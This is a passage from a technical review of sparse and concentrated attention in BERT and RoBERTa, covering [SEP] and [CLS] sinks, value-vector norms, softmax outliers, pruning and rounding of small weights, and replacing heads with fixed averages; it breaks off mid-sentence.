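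The diagonal heads matter far more because of their attention within a sentence. Accuracy barely changed, at 82.3%, when Guan and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to other sentences, but it fell to 17.0% when they blocked attention within the sentence.

Replacing a head's weights with uniform ones is a rough test of whether broad heads only compute an average. For the dense heads, this caused a loss of 8.2 points, so their small differences in weight do carry some information. In all four groups, using an average was worse than removing the heads. The gap is largest for the vertical and dense-and-vertical heads, probably because an average over the whole text adds something to the token vectors that is unlike what the later layers normally process.

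This shows that one can't replace the attention of a trained model's broad heads with an even spread and expect the same accuracy. It doesn't refute Ramsauer and colleagues' proposal to replace broad heads with fixed bell curves, because those curves have learned centres and widths, and the rest of the network could adapt to them during training.

Guan and colleagues also clustered the heads of the pretrained model and of versions fine-tuned on two other tasks. Many heads stayed in the same group, and the changes were mostly in the highest layers. Ji and colleagues found similar counts for pretrained and SQuAD-tuned models, which fits this result. The clusters were fairly stable. When Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering ten times with random halves of the data, 94% to 96% of the assignments agreed for each model.

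### Smaller BERT models measured in 2025

In *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) regard highly focused attention as a weakness of small models. They argue that when attention collapses onto a few tokens, a model with few layers has little chance to pick up indirect connections between the other tokens. They recalculate each attention row using the rows of the other tokens, to shift weight away from tokens that already receive a lot of it.

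They pretrained three sizes of BERT from scratch, with and without this change. For each size, they then reported the mean sparsity of representative attention maps from the deeper layers, using SQuAD inputs of up to 120 tokens:

| Model | Layers and heads per layer | Mean sparsity, ordinary attention | Mean sparsity, modified attention | SQuAD accuracy, ordinary | SQuAD accuracy, modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
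| BERT-Mini | 4 layers, 4 heads | 0.906 | 0.895 | 19.2% | 24.1% |
| BERT-Small | 4 layers, 8 heads | 0.891 | 0.883 | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| BERT-Medium | 8 layers, 8 heads | 0.918 | 0.868 | 49.1% | 50.4% |

A sparsity of 0.906 presumably means that about 91% of the weights are below some small threshold, but Lee and colleagues do not state the threshold. Their figures therefore cannot be compared with Ji and colleagues' counts, but they can be used to compare the ordinary and modified versions of a model, assuming the threshold was the same for both.

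The maps also come only from selected deeper layers, so they don't show that 90% sparsity is typical of small BERTs or that sparsity rises with depth. The entropies that Lee and colleagues plotted for every layer are more useful for these questions. They show the ordinary models' attention narrowing in the deeper layers, most clearly in the smaller models. However, the deepest layer of a four-layer network has to perform the functions of both the middle and final layers of BERT-base, so it is hard to say which part of the larger model's profile it should resemble.

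It is also unclear whether focused attention limited these models' performance. Sparsity fell by far the most in BERT-Medium, but its SQuAD accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. BERT-Mini gained 4.9 points with a much smaller fall in sparsity, and BERT-Small became slightly less accurate. Lee and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the smaller differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

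## Special tokens and differences between tokens in one head

Much of the concentrated attention in BERT goes to tokens with almost no meaning of their own. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], the marker at the end of each stretch of text. A full 128-token segment contains two [SEP] tokens, so even attention would give them about 1.6% of the total. These layers include the ones where BERT-base's heads are most focused.

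### Which tokens receive the attention

Heads in the early layers tend to attend to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deepest layers to periods and commas. Together, these tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention.

Punctuation gets some of this attention because it is common. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same Wikipedia segments. Its counts imply that periods and commas make up 8.4% of the tokens, compared with 1.6% for [SEP] and 0.8% for [CLS]. A head that spread its attention evenly across all tokens would therefore give 8.4% of it to periods and commas.

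Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT treats these tokens differently because [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and are never masked during training, while periods and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". A version of BERT trained on lowercase text showed a similar pattern, so it is probably not an accident of one training run.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks and measured the attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. They expected some of the vertical stripes on attention heat maps to fall on these linguistically important words. In a few tasks, fine-tuning increased some heads' attention to nouns, objects or negation words, but these weights were negligible compared with those of [CLS] and [SEP]. In all the tasks, earlier layers gave more attention to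 [CLS] and later layers to [SEP].

Kovaleva and colleagues also labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them. Depending on the task, the classifier put between 32% and 61% of the maps in a class with no fixed pattern. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could be picking up linguistic structure, beyond attending to neighbours and special tokens.

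### A way for a head to do nothing

Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This counts against the explanation that other tokens attend to [SEP] for information it has collected about its stretch of text. To collect that information, [SEP] would have to attend broadly to the words.

Clark and colleagues propose that a head can attend to [SEP] as a "no-op", a programmers' term for an instruction that has no effect. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs. The head picks the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Most words are not direct objects, but the softmax still makes their attention weights sum to 1, so they have to attend to something. In this head, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

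To test the idea, they calculated how sensitive BERT's error in predicting masked words is to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the error hardly responds to the weights on [SEP]. The formula for the head's output shows what this sensitivity depends on. If L is the prediction error, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

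A token with a very short value vector $v_j$ therefore always has a small gradient, however much attention it receives.

The gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed. In a real row, more attention to [SEP] means less attention to other tokens, which can affect the output. The test therefore supports the view that [SEP] itself adds little to the output, but it doesn't show that moving head 8-10's attention from a verb to [SEP] would be harmless.

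If this explanation is right, a head with focused attention may not be using the content of the text. A row with 95% of its attention on [SEP] has a 50% count and a 90% count of 1, as does a row with 95% on the relevant verb. The low counts in BERT's middle layers could come from heads that attend to the relevant word, heads that do nothing, or a mixture of both.

*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) also found that attention weights are a poor guide to where a head's information comes from. It traced each head's output back to the original input tokens and found that, in heads that put most of their attention on [SEP] and [CLS], the largest contributions tended to come from words close to the attending token.

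### Weights and the size of value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each token actually adds to a head's output. After a head has combined the value vectors, the layer multiplies the result by an output matrix. Because both steps are linear, one can apply the matrix to each value vector first:

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $b^V$ is a learned constant vector and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The head's output for token i is then the sum of the vectors $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and the size of token j's contribution is

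$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A made-up row of 52 tokens shows how much this can change the picture:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Size of contribution | Share of all contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [SEP] | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 47% |
| The relevant verb | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 32% |
| 50 other tokens together | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 21% |

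By weight, one token is enough to reach 90%. By size of contribution, it takes 29.

In BERT-base, the special tokens and punctuation had remarkably large weights but generally made small contributions. The two factors partly cancel out. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector, which is −1 if the largest weights always go with the shortest vectors and 0 if there is no such tendency:

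| Tokens receiving attention | Correlation between weight and vector length |
| --- | --- |
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

This explains how a head can give [SEP] most of its attention and still produce little output, and it is consistent with the small gradients that Clark and colleagues measured. Ordinary words with larger weights do not tend to have shorter vectors, so the weights are a better guide to their contribution than to that of [SEP].

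Common words in general have shorter vectors. Across the vocabulary, a word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT thus reduces the influence of frequent words mainly through their shorter vectors, which a profile based on attention weights cannot show.

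Vector lengths also have limits as a measure. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out when the head adds them, so the lengths of the contributions don't add up to the length of the output. Kobayashi and colleagues also left RoBERTa for future work, so their figures don't directly cover `<s>` and `</s>`.

The results also don't justify ignoring the special tokens. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, warns against drawing conclusions only from the attention between words if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. A large weight on [SEP] matters at least because it limits how much the words in the same row can contribute.

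### Why doing nothing requires extreme scores

Within a head, a token's value vector is the same whichever token attends to it. Head 8-10 therefore cannot make the verb's value vector small for an adverb and large for the verb's object. To add almost nothing to the adverb's representation, it must put nearly all of the adverb's attention on a token whose value vector is always small.

The softmax makes this difficult because it never gives a weight of exactly zero. Suppose one token's score is higher than the scores of the other n − 1 tokens, which are all equal. To leave the others a total share r of the attention, the gap has to be

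$$g = \ln\frac{(n-1)(1-r)}{r}$$

For a row of 128 tokens, this gives:

| Attention left for the other 127 tokens | Score gap needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.0 |
| 1% | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 11.8 |
| 0.01% | 14.1 |

Each further reduction by a factor of ten adds about 2.3 to the gap, and no finite gap reduces the share to zero.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) argue that this creates extreme values elsewhere in the network. Layer normalization rescales the token vectors before they reach the next attention layer, which limits how large the scores can get. To produce a large gap between scores, the feed-forward network in the layer below has to output very large values in a few entries of certain tokens' vectors. Training keeps pushing these values up because the softmax never outputs exactly zero.

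They looked for such numbers in a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, counting any activation more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. In the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11, outliers occurred in only a few of the 768 entries, and more than 97% of them were at the positions of [SEP], periods and commas. Bondarenko and colleagues then examined the attention head they matched to the entry with the most outliers. For some texts, it gave almost all of its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small. In other cases it gave part of its attention to other tokens, and so updated some token vectors but not others. (The match between entry and head is loose, because every head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 entries.)

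A retraining experiment provides stronger evidence. Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch with two alternative ways of producing little or no output. One was a learned gate that multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The other was a clipped softmax, which in its simplest form replaces each weight with

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((1-\gamma)\,\alpha_{ij} + \gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

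where γ is slightly below zero and "clip" raises negative results to 0. With γ = −0.025, every weight below about 0.024 becomes exactly zero. In a 128-token row, even attention gives each token only 0.008, so a head can switch itself off by spreading its attention evenly.

The largest activation averaged 735 with ordinary softmax, 21.5 with the clipped softmax and 39.2 with the gate. Both changes left the models about as good at predicting masked words. Perplexity, a measure of error, was 4.39 with the clipped softmax and 4.45 with the gate, compared with 4.49 with ordinary softmax. Most of the extreme values disappeared when heads had another way to do nothing, as expected from the explanation.

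However, clipping can hurt performance after fine-tuning. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, saw the same do-nothing pattern in ordinary BERT-base, but found that a BERT pretrained with the clipped softmax averaged only 68.1 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 81.7 for the ordinary model.

They suspect that the loss comes largely from the difference in text length between pretraining and fine-tuning. In the example above, a row of 128 equal weights becomes all zeros. In a text of 32 tokens, each equal weight is 0.031, which is above the cutoff, and the clipped weights add up to 0.225. A head that adds nothing in long texts would therefore add an average of all the words in short ones. When Liao and Monz adjusted the clipping to the length of the text, the average rose to 73.8, so length explains only part of the loss.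 Their result concerns clipping as a remedy for the outliers and doesn't contradict the explanation of what causes them.

### Attention sinks and the geometric explanation

Researchers have used the term "attention sink" since 2023, at first for text-generating models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. By this definition, a verb that receives 95% of its object's attention is not a sink.

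Their survey treats [SEP] and [CLS] as the sinks of BERT and RoBERTa, and notes that researchers had described the pattern in these models well before it became prominent in larger ones. As evidence for this family, it shows Clark and colleagues' plot of BERT.

One numerical test in the survey cannot work for BERT without adjustment. It sums the attention each token receives and looks for totals far above the average, for example 1,000 times as large. In a sequence of n tokens, the weights each token assigns sum to 1, so the average total received is 1 and no token can receive more than n. BERT's limit is 512 tokens, so no token can reach 1,000 times the average. If two [SEP] tokens equally share half of the attention in a 128-token segment, each receives 32 times the average.

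Su and colleagues also link BERT's sinks to a geometric explanation. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue that sinks are reference points. Attention scores depend on the angles between query and key vectors, and in their view a network needs fixed points to keep these angles consistent. If all tokens attend to the same token, each can be placed in relation to it.

They tested BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer multilingual model closely related to RoBERTa, on Wikipedia sentences about science and medicine, each 6 to 50 tokens long. In early layers, the heads that specialised in one token all focused on the opening marker, [CLS] or `<s>`. In later layers, they focused on the closing marker, [SEP] or `</s>`. The BERT result agrees with the earlier studies, and the XLM-RoBERTa result extends the pattern to that model.

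The share of attention going to sinks also rose with depth, from 32% in BERT's first layer to 77% in its last. For these figures, Ruscio and colleagues identified sinks with an 80th-percentile cutoff. The top fifth of the weights always hold at least 20% of the attention, so 32% is only mild concentration. In XLM-RoBERTa-large, the share started at 28%, peaked at 85% in layer 21 and fell to 44% in the last layer.

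Ruscio and colleagues attribute the shift from the first token to the last partly to the way these models encode position. Both add a learned vector for each position, which can mark particular places in the text. Many text-generating models instead rotate the queries and keys according to position, and the first token stands out because it is not rotated. This explanation fits BERT's [CLS] better than its [SEP]. [CLS] is always first, but the position of the closing [SEP] depends on the length of the text, so a position vector alone cannot identify it.

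They also measured what happens to the differences between attention distributions when they remove the sinks. In BERT's layers 5 to 9, the distributions became more different from one another, which they interpret as a loss of the common reference. But a sink is by definition something that many rows have in common, so removing it should make them less alike under either explanation. (They describe the opposite effect in both the first and the last layer, yet BERT's last layer showed a slight change in the same direction as the middle ones.)

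They also found that the changes in BERT's token vectors tend to point in the same direction as the sink's value vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81. This fits the idea of a shared reference direction. It also fits the do-nothing explanation, because cosine similarity ignores length, and a head that gives a sink most of its attention can produce a tiny output that points in the same direction as the sink's value vector.

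The two explanations are partly compatible, because a token that is always present could serve both as a fixed point and as a place to send unneeded attention. The do-nothing explanation has more direct support in BERT, from value vectors, gradients and retraining. The geometric explanation is meant to explain why the preferred token differs between layers and between kinds of model, which the do-nothing explanation leaves open.

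Evidence from text-generating models suggests that no single explanation of sinks covers every architecture. Ruscio and colleagues expected some changes to the rotation method to produce additional sinks, but *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that CodeLlama and several other model families don't have them, even though they use very large values for a setting that slows the rotation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce sinks in GPT-2 and notes that other models lacking one or another of these components still have sinks.

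Sinks can also do different things within one model. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast, meaning that they add the same substantial vector to many tokens. Both kinds produce the same vertical stripe. To tell them apart, one has to look at the value vectors. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention in a row and the head's output is no longer than δ, the length of the sink's value vector must satisfy

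$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \leq \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

where V is the length of the longest value vector. With V = 1, a sink that gets 90% of the attention in a row with an output no longer than 0.05 can have a value vector of at most 0.17.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, an image model. In the early and middle layers, many sinks were the do-nothing kind, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, many were the broadcasting kind, with value vectors of normal length that gave other tokens a shared update. Setting a broadcasting sink's value vector to zero changed the model's final image vectors, while doing the same to a do-nothing sink hardly affected them.

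They did not test BERT. The strong negative correlation for [SEP] in BERT suggests that [SEP] mostly lets heads do nothing, but a few of the 144 heads could use it to broadcast without this showing in the average. This is less clear for [CLS], whose correlation is only half as strong.

### Differences between the rows of one head

The vertical stripes show how much attention a token receives. Tokens in the same head can also differ in how they distribute their own attention. Ji and colleagues measured this with dispersion, the standard deviation of the bin in which each row's cumulative histogram reaches 0.5.

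Dispersion was generally higher in the deep layers of pretrained RoBERTa and of RoBERTa fine-tuned on SQuAD. These two models differed mainly in layer 11, where dispersion dropped in the pretrained model. Dispersion did not rise with depth in a RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, and it rarely did in the BERT models.

Ji and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may explain the different result for SST-2, since the last layers adapt most to the task. Kovaleva and colleagues had found this in BERT, where the last two layers' attention changed most in six of seven tasks. However, the two fine-tuned models also ran on different kinds of text, which could explain the difference too. Ji and colleagues say the difference needs more investigation.

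Sinks could be one source of dispersion. Suppose two tokens in a head divide their attention among the ordinary words in the same proportions, but one gives 50% of its attention to a sink and the other gives it 99.9%. The second token's other weights are then 500 times smaller, which shifts the middle of its histogram down by 2.7 orders of magnitude. A head would therefore have high dispersion if it did almost nothing for some tokens, because nearly all their attention went to the sink, while other tokens gave the sink much less.

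Histograms don't show which token received each weight, so a head with low dispersion may still treat its tokens very differently. For example, it could send a direct object's attention to the verb and an adverb's to [SEP].

### Tokens that form a separate cluster

In some heads, the histograms of most tokens lie close together while a small group forms a cluster of its own. Ji and colleagues listed all the heads where they saw this:

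| Layer | Heads in pretrained RoBERTa | Heads in pretrained BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8, 10, 12 | none |
| 2 | 3, 5, 10 | none |
| 3 | 2, 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4, 9 | none |
| 5 | 2, 7, 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 5, 11, 12 | none |
| 7 | 3 | none |
| 8 | 7 | none |
| 9 to 12 | none | none |

That makes 18 of RoBERTa's 144 heads and 2 of BERT's. The paper gives no numerical rule for what counts as a separate cluster, so the exact numbers depend partly on judgment. Still, the difference between the models is large. In RoBERTa, the outliers include `<s>`, `</s>`, "and", colons and periods. In BERT, they are [CLS] and [SEP].

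These heads are all in the first eight layers, although RoBERTa's dispersion is highest in the deep ones. This can happen because a small cluster has little effect on a standard deviation. If 5 of 320 rows have medians three orders of magnitude from the rest, and the medians within each group are identical, the standard deviation is 0.37 orders of magnitude. If the rows split evenly into two such groups only one order apart, it is 0.5. High dispersion therefore points to differences among many tokens rather than a few unusual ones like those in the clusters.

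The unusual rows can be either more or less sparse than the rest. In RoBERTa's head 2-3, the rows of `<s>`, `</s>`, "and", a colon and the word piece "le" form a less sparse cluster. In head 4-4, the rows of `<s>` and a period form a sparser one. A token that receives a lot of attention can therefore distribute its own either broadly or narrowly. BERT's special tokens also differ in this way, with [SEP] giving nearly all of its attention to [SEP] tokens and [CLS] attending very broadly in the last layer.

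Ji and colleagues therefore conclude that methods that save computation by skipping small weights may have to treat special tokens, function words and punctuation separately in some heads.

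## What happens when small attention weights are removed or rounded

Skipping small attention weights only makes sense if a model still works without them. Ji and colleagues tested this at a series of thresholds, setting every weight below the threshold to zero while the model ran, without retraining it. On SQuAD they counted answers that exactly matched the reference, and on SST-2 they measured accuracy. For masked-word prediction they used pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the hidden words higher probabilities.

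### Removing weights below a threshold

Removing more than 80% of the models' attention weights lowered performance by only 0.1% to 1.3%. Pretrained BERT kept 99.9% of its performance on masked words with 87% of the weights set to zero. A threshold of 0.001 removed about 80% of the weights, averaged over all heads. A row that spreads its attention evenly over 320 tokens has weights of about 0.003 and would lose none of them, while a row that focuses on very few tokens would lose nearly all.

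Removing attention weights hurt RoBERTa's performance more on sentiment analysis than on its other tasks. Ji and colleagues took this as a sign that models differ in how much sparsity they tolerate, but text length might also explain it. Removing 80% of the weights leaves each token attending to 64 tokens in a 320-token text, but only 5 in a 25-token sentence from a film review.

Padding could also inflate these percentages, because its weights are zero before the test begins.

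### Rounding the weights that remain

Ji and colleagues also tested how precisely attention weights need to be represented. With k bits, a weight can take $2^k$ values, so 3 bits allow eight and 2 bits allow four. They divided the range of weights into bins and replaced each weight with the midpoint of its bin. Linear rounding uses bins of equal width, while logarithmic rounding uses bins that each span the same ratio, which puts more bins among the small weights.

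They ran both methods with and without first removing all weights below 0.001. Here is what 3-bit rounding does to four weights, according to their procedures:

| Original weight | Linear, with or without removal | Logarithmic, without removal | Logarithmic, after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.0044 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.00075 | 0 |

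Removing weights below 0.001 before linear rounding makes almost no difference. The bins are 0.125 wide, and the procedure sets every weight in the lowest bin to zero, so these small weights become zero either way. Starting the range at 0.001 instead of 0 barely moves the other bins.

Removing small weights first makes a large difference to logarithmic rounding. Without removal, eight bins cover the range from $10^{-10}$ to 1, and five of them are used for weights below 0.0002. The top bin runs from 0.056 to 1, so the method rounds 6% of the attention and 90% of it to the same value. After removal, one value represents zero and the other seven cover the range from 0.001 to 1.

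When small weights were removed first, 3-bit logarithmic rounding lowered accuracy on SQuAD by 0.8% of its original value for RoBERTa and 1.5% for BERT. On sentiment analysis, RoBERTa lost only 0.7% with 2 bits, although it had been more sensitive to removal alone on this task than on SQuAD. The rounding procedures don't rescale the rows afterwards, so the weights no longer add up to 1. For example, a weight of 0.9 on one token is rounded down to 0.61, which shrinks the head's output by about a third.

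Ji and colleagues then varied the threshold for 2-bit logarithmic rounding and got the best results at 0.01. Accuracy fell if the threshold was above 0.01 or below 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 may work better than 0.001 because its three nonzero values, about 0.02, 0.1 and 0.46, represent the large weights more closely than the values for 0.001, which are about 0.003, 0.03 and 0.3. Raising the threshold further would represent the large weights more closely still, but would also discard weights that matter.

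In a long text, even a threshold of 0.01 can remove a head's entire output. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 320 tokens, each weight is about 0.003, so the threshold sets them all to zero. The model remains accurate despite this, which is consistent with the results of Guan and colleagues, who removed 100 dense heads from BERT-large and lost only about three points on SQuAD.

To see whether good rounding preserves the distribution of weights, Ji and colleagues compared the histograms before and after 3-bit rounding on 100 SQuAD items. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical histograms. For two histograms P and Q with average M, it is

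$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b P_b \ln\frac{P_b}{M_b} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_b Q_b \ln\frac{Q_b}{M_b}$$

where b runs over the bins. The largest possible value is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms.

| Rounding method | Without removal | After removing weights below 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Logarithmic | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Logarithmic rounding had the lower divergence and, for most numbers of bits, the better accuracy. But when small weights were also removed, its divergence rose from 0.55 to 0.58 and its accuracy improved. Moving thousands of tiny weights to zero changes a histogram a lot because the histogram counts every weight equally. The effect on the head's output can still be negligible, since the output depends on the weights' values. Ji and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

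### When removing small weights has a small effect

Whether a head's output changes much depends on the total attention removed and on the value vectors of the tokens that lose it. Let m be the total weight of the omitted tokens in a row. Let $\tilde{o}$ be the output from the kept tokens after rescaling their weights to sum to 1, and $\bar{v}$ the weighted average of the omitted value vectors. The full output is then

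$$o = (1-m)\,\tilde{o} + m\,\bar{v}$$

and subtracting it from $\tilde{o}$ gives the error:

$$\tilde{o} - o = m\,(\tilde{o} - \bar{v})$$

Both $\tilde{o}$ and $\bar{v}$ are averages of value vectors, so neither can be longer than the longest value vector, $V_{\max}$. Their difference can be at most twice as long, which gives the bound that Yang and Li state:

$$\|\tilde{o} - o\| \leq 2\,V_{\max}\,m$$

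Without rescaling, as in the test by Ji and colleagues, the error is the missing part, $m\bar{v}$, whose length is at most $V_{\max}m$.

The threshold doesn't appear in either bound. Suppose a row of 512 tokens gives 500 of them a weight of 0.0009 each, and the other 12 share the rest equally. A threshold of 0.001 removes 98% of the weights, all of them tiny, and 45% of the attention. If every value vector has length 1 and the 12 kept vectors are identical, the error depends on where the other 500 point:

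| Omitted value vectors | Error without rescaling | Error with rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same as the kept ones | 0.45 | 0 |
| Half in one direction, half in the opposite one | 0 | 0.45 |
| Independent random directions | about 0.02 | about 0.45 |
| All opposite to the kept ones | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The full output has a length between 0.1 and 1 in these cases, so some of the errors are at least as large as the output. Rescaling helps if the omitted tokens resemble the kept ones, and hurts if the omitted tokens cancel out.

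Yang and Li tested whether a generic correction could replace the omitted part. In five text-generating models with inputs of about 4,000 tokens, they kept the 64 largest weights and added various vectors to the result. Adding a random vector of the right length made the error 1.41 times as large as adding nothing, as expected for a vector unrelated to the missing one. Adding the omitted part from a different document was no better, at 1.44. The small weights therefore contribute something specific to each text, which nobody can restore without knowing the values involved.

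In BERT and RoBERTa, the threshold alone also does little to guarantee a small error, but several things can keep the error small. In very focused rows, the removed weights can add up to almost nothing. In broad rows, the omitted values may partly cancel. The layer also adds the head's output to a vector that already carries information from earlier layers. A classifier's answer changes only if the error is large enough to give another answer the highest score. The good accuracy is evidence that some combination of these things happens on the tasks tested, but it might not carry over to other tasks.

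Gradients give some further support within a single head. *Telling BERT's full story* measured how strongly each head's output responds to changes in each incoming token vector, using pretrained BERT-base and 1,800 short texts. The average correlation between this response and the attention weight was above 0.7 in all but two heads, and above 0.85 in 90% of heads. The correlation is high largely because the attention formula multiplies each token's effect on the output by its weight. It also applies only to the vectors entering the head's layer, which already mix information from many words.

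### Replacing whole heads with fixed averages

To compute the fixed bell curves they proposed for broad heads, Ramsauer and colleagues place the n positions at equal distances $p_1$ to $p_n$ between −1 and 1, and give token i the weights

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{z_i}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p_j - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right)$$

where training sets the centre $\mu_i$ and width $\sigma_i$, and $z_i$ makes the row sum to 1. The widths start between 0.75 and 1.25, so a new head averages over most of the text. Training could make it much narrower. At 512 tokens, a width of 0.01 would put about 95% of the attention on ten neighbouring positions. Starting each curve at its own token or at a random position made no difference in practice, but Ramsauer and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the proposal.

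In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested a related replacement on the pretrained base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later encoder. For each head, they averaged the attention maps over a task's training texts, position by position. They then used this average for every text, so token 5 gave token 8 the same weight whatever the words were. They froze the models' parameters, because fine-tuning would let the models adapt, and trained a small classifier on the token vectors from all layers.

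Replacing every head's attention with its average lowered performance by a mean of 8%. Replacing it in half the heads usually made little difference and sometimes improved the results. That half was chosen by first letting training mix each head's own attention with its average, then picking the heads that relied least on their own attention.

The 8% makes attention look more dispensable than it is, because the classifier can do quite well with no attention at all. For RoBERTa-base, Hassid and colleagues also report results with all attention weights set to zero. The last column below uses those results to work out how much of the benefit of ordinary attention the constant averages preserve:

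| Task | Ordinary attention | Constant averages | All weights zero | Benefit preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
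| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

Constant averages are nearly enough for finding names and parts of speech, where a word's neighbours tell the model most of what it needs. They preserve only a quarter of the benefit on MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences. (The paper's text puts the largest drop at 20%. The fall on CoLA from 0.47 to 0.31 is a third of the original score, so the 20% probably means points on a 100-point scale.)

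An averaged attention map can be focused even though it is the same for every text. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token is very focused, but its weights hardly depend on what the text says. About 90% of the averaged maps had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on the special tokens. Hassid and colleagues had moved the special tokens to fixed positions, so an averaged map could put weight on them in every text. The focus of these maps helps to explain why using them in place of the original weights did much less damage than the uniform weights that Guan and colleagues used in BERT-large.

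Performance fell more on masked-word prediction than on the other tasks. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which multiplies the perplexity by 2.7 to 4.5 if the logarithm is natural. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models being specialised in the task they were pretrained on. They cite ELECTRA as evidence, an encoder pretrained to spot replaced words, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting masked words, so its performance had less room to fall.

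BERT kept nearly all of its performance on this same task when Ji and colleagues removed 87% of the weights. Removing small weights leaves the large ones in positions that depend on the text, whereas averaging over texts puts them in the same positions for every text. Masked-word prediction seems to depend heavily on which tokens get the large weights in a particular text, and very little on the small weights.

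The stronger models also lost more performance when their attention was held fixed. This is consistent with stronger models making better use of attention, but the comparison covers only six models from three families.

### Whether focused heads matter more

If large weights account for most of attention's effect, focused heads may be the most important ones. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) tested this on translation models with 48 encoder heads. The paper defined a head's confidence as its largest attention weight in each row, averaged over rows. It estimated importance by tracing the predicted word's score backwards through the network and dividing it among the parts that produced it.

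Confidence and importance agreed fairly well. Heads that attended to an adjacent token were among the most important, and their average largest weight was always above 0.8. The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which attended to rare words and had low confidence. In a model trained on film subtitles, excluding sentences made up only of very common words, this head attended most to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%.

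Voita and colleagues then continued training with a penalty for each head still in use, so that the model gradually switched heads off. On one English-Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. The last heads to be removed were mostly those that attended to neighbouring or grammatically related words. This doesn't show that the 38 heads were useless in the original model, because the encoder kept training and the remaining heads could have learned to do some of what the removed ones did.

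The definition of confidence leaves out attention to the end-of-sentence symbol. A similar measure for BERT would leave out [SEP]. Unlike the counts and the entropy, it would not rate a head as focused when the head does nothing and puts its attention on [SEP]. Leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol may partly explain why confidence predicted importance.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that BERT can also lose many heads without much effect, in this case with no further training. Their importance score doesn't use the shape of the attention at all. It multiplies a head's output by a number $g_h$, normally 1, and measures how sensitive the model's error L is to it:

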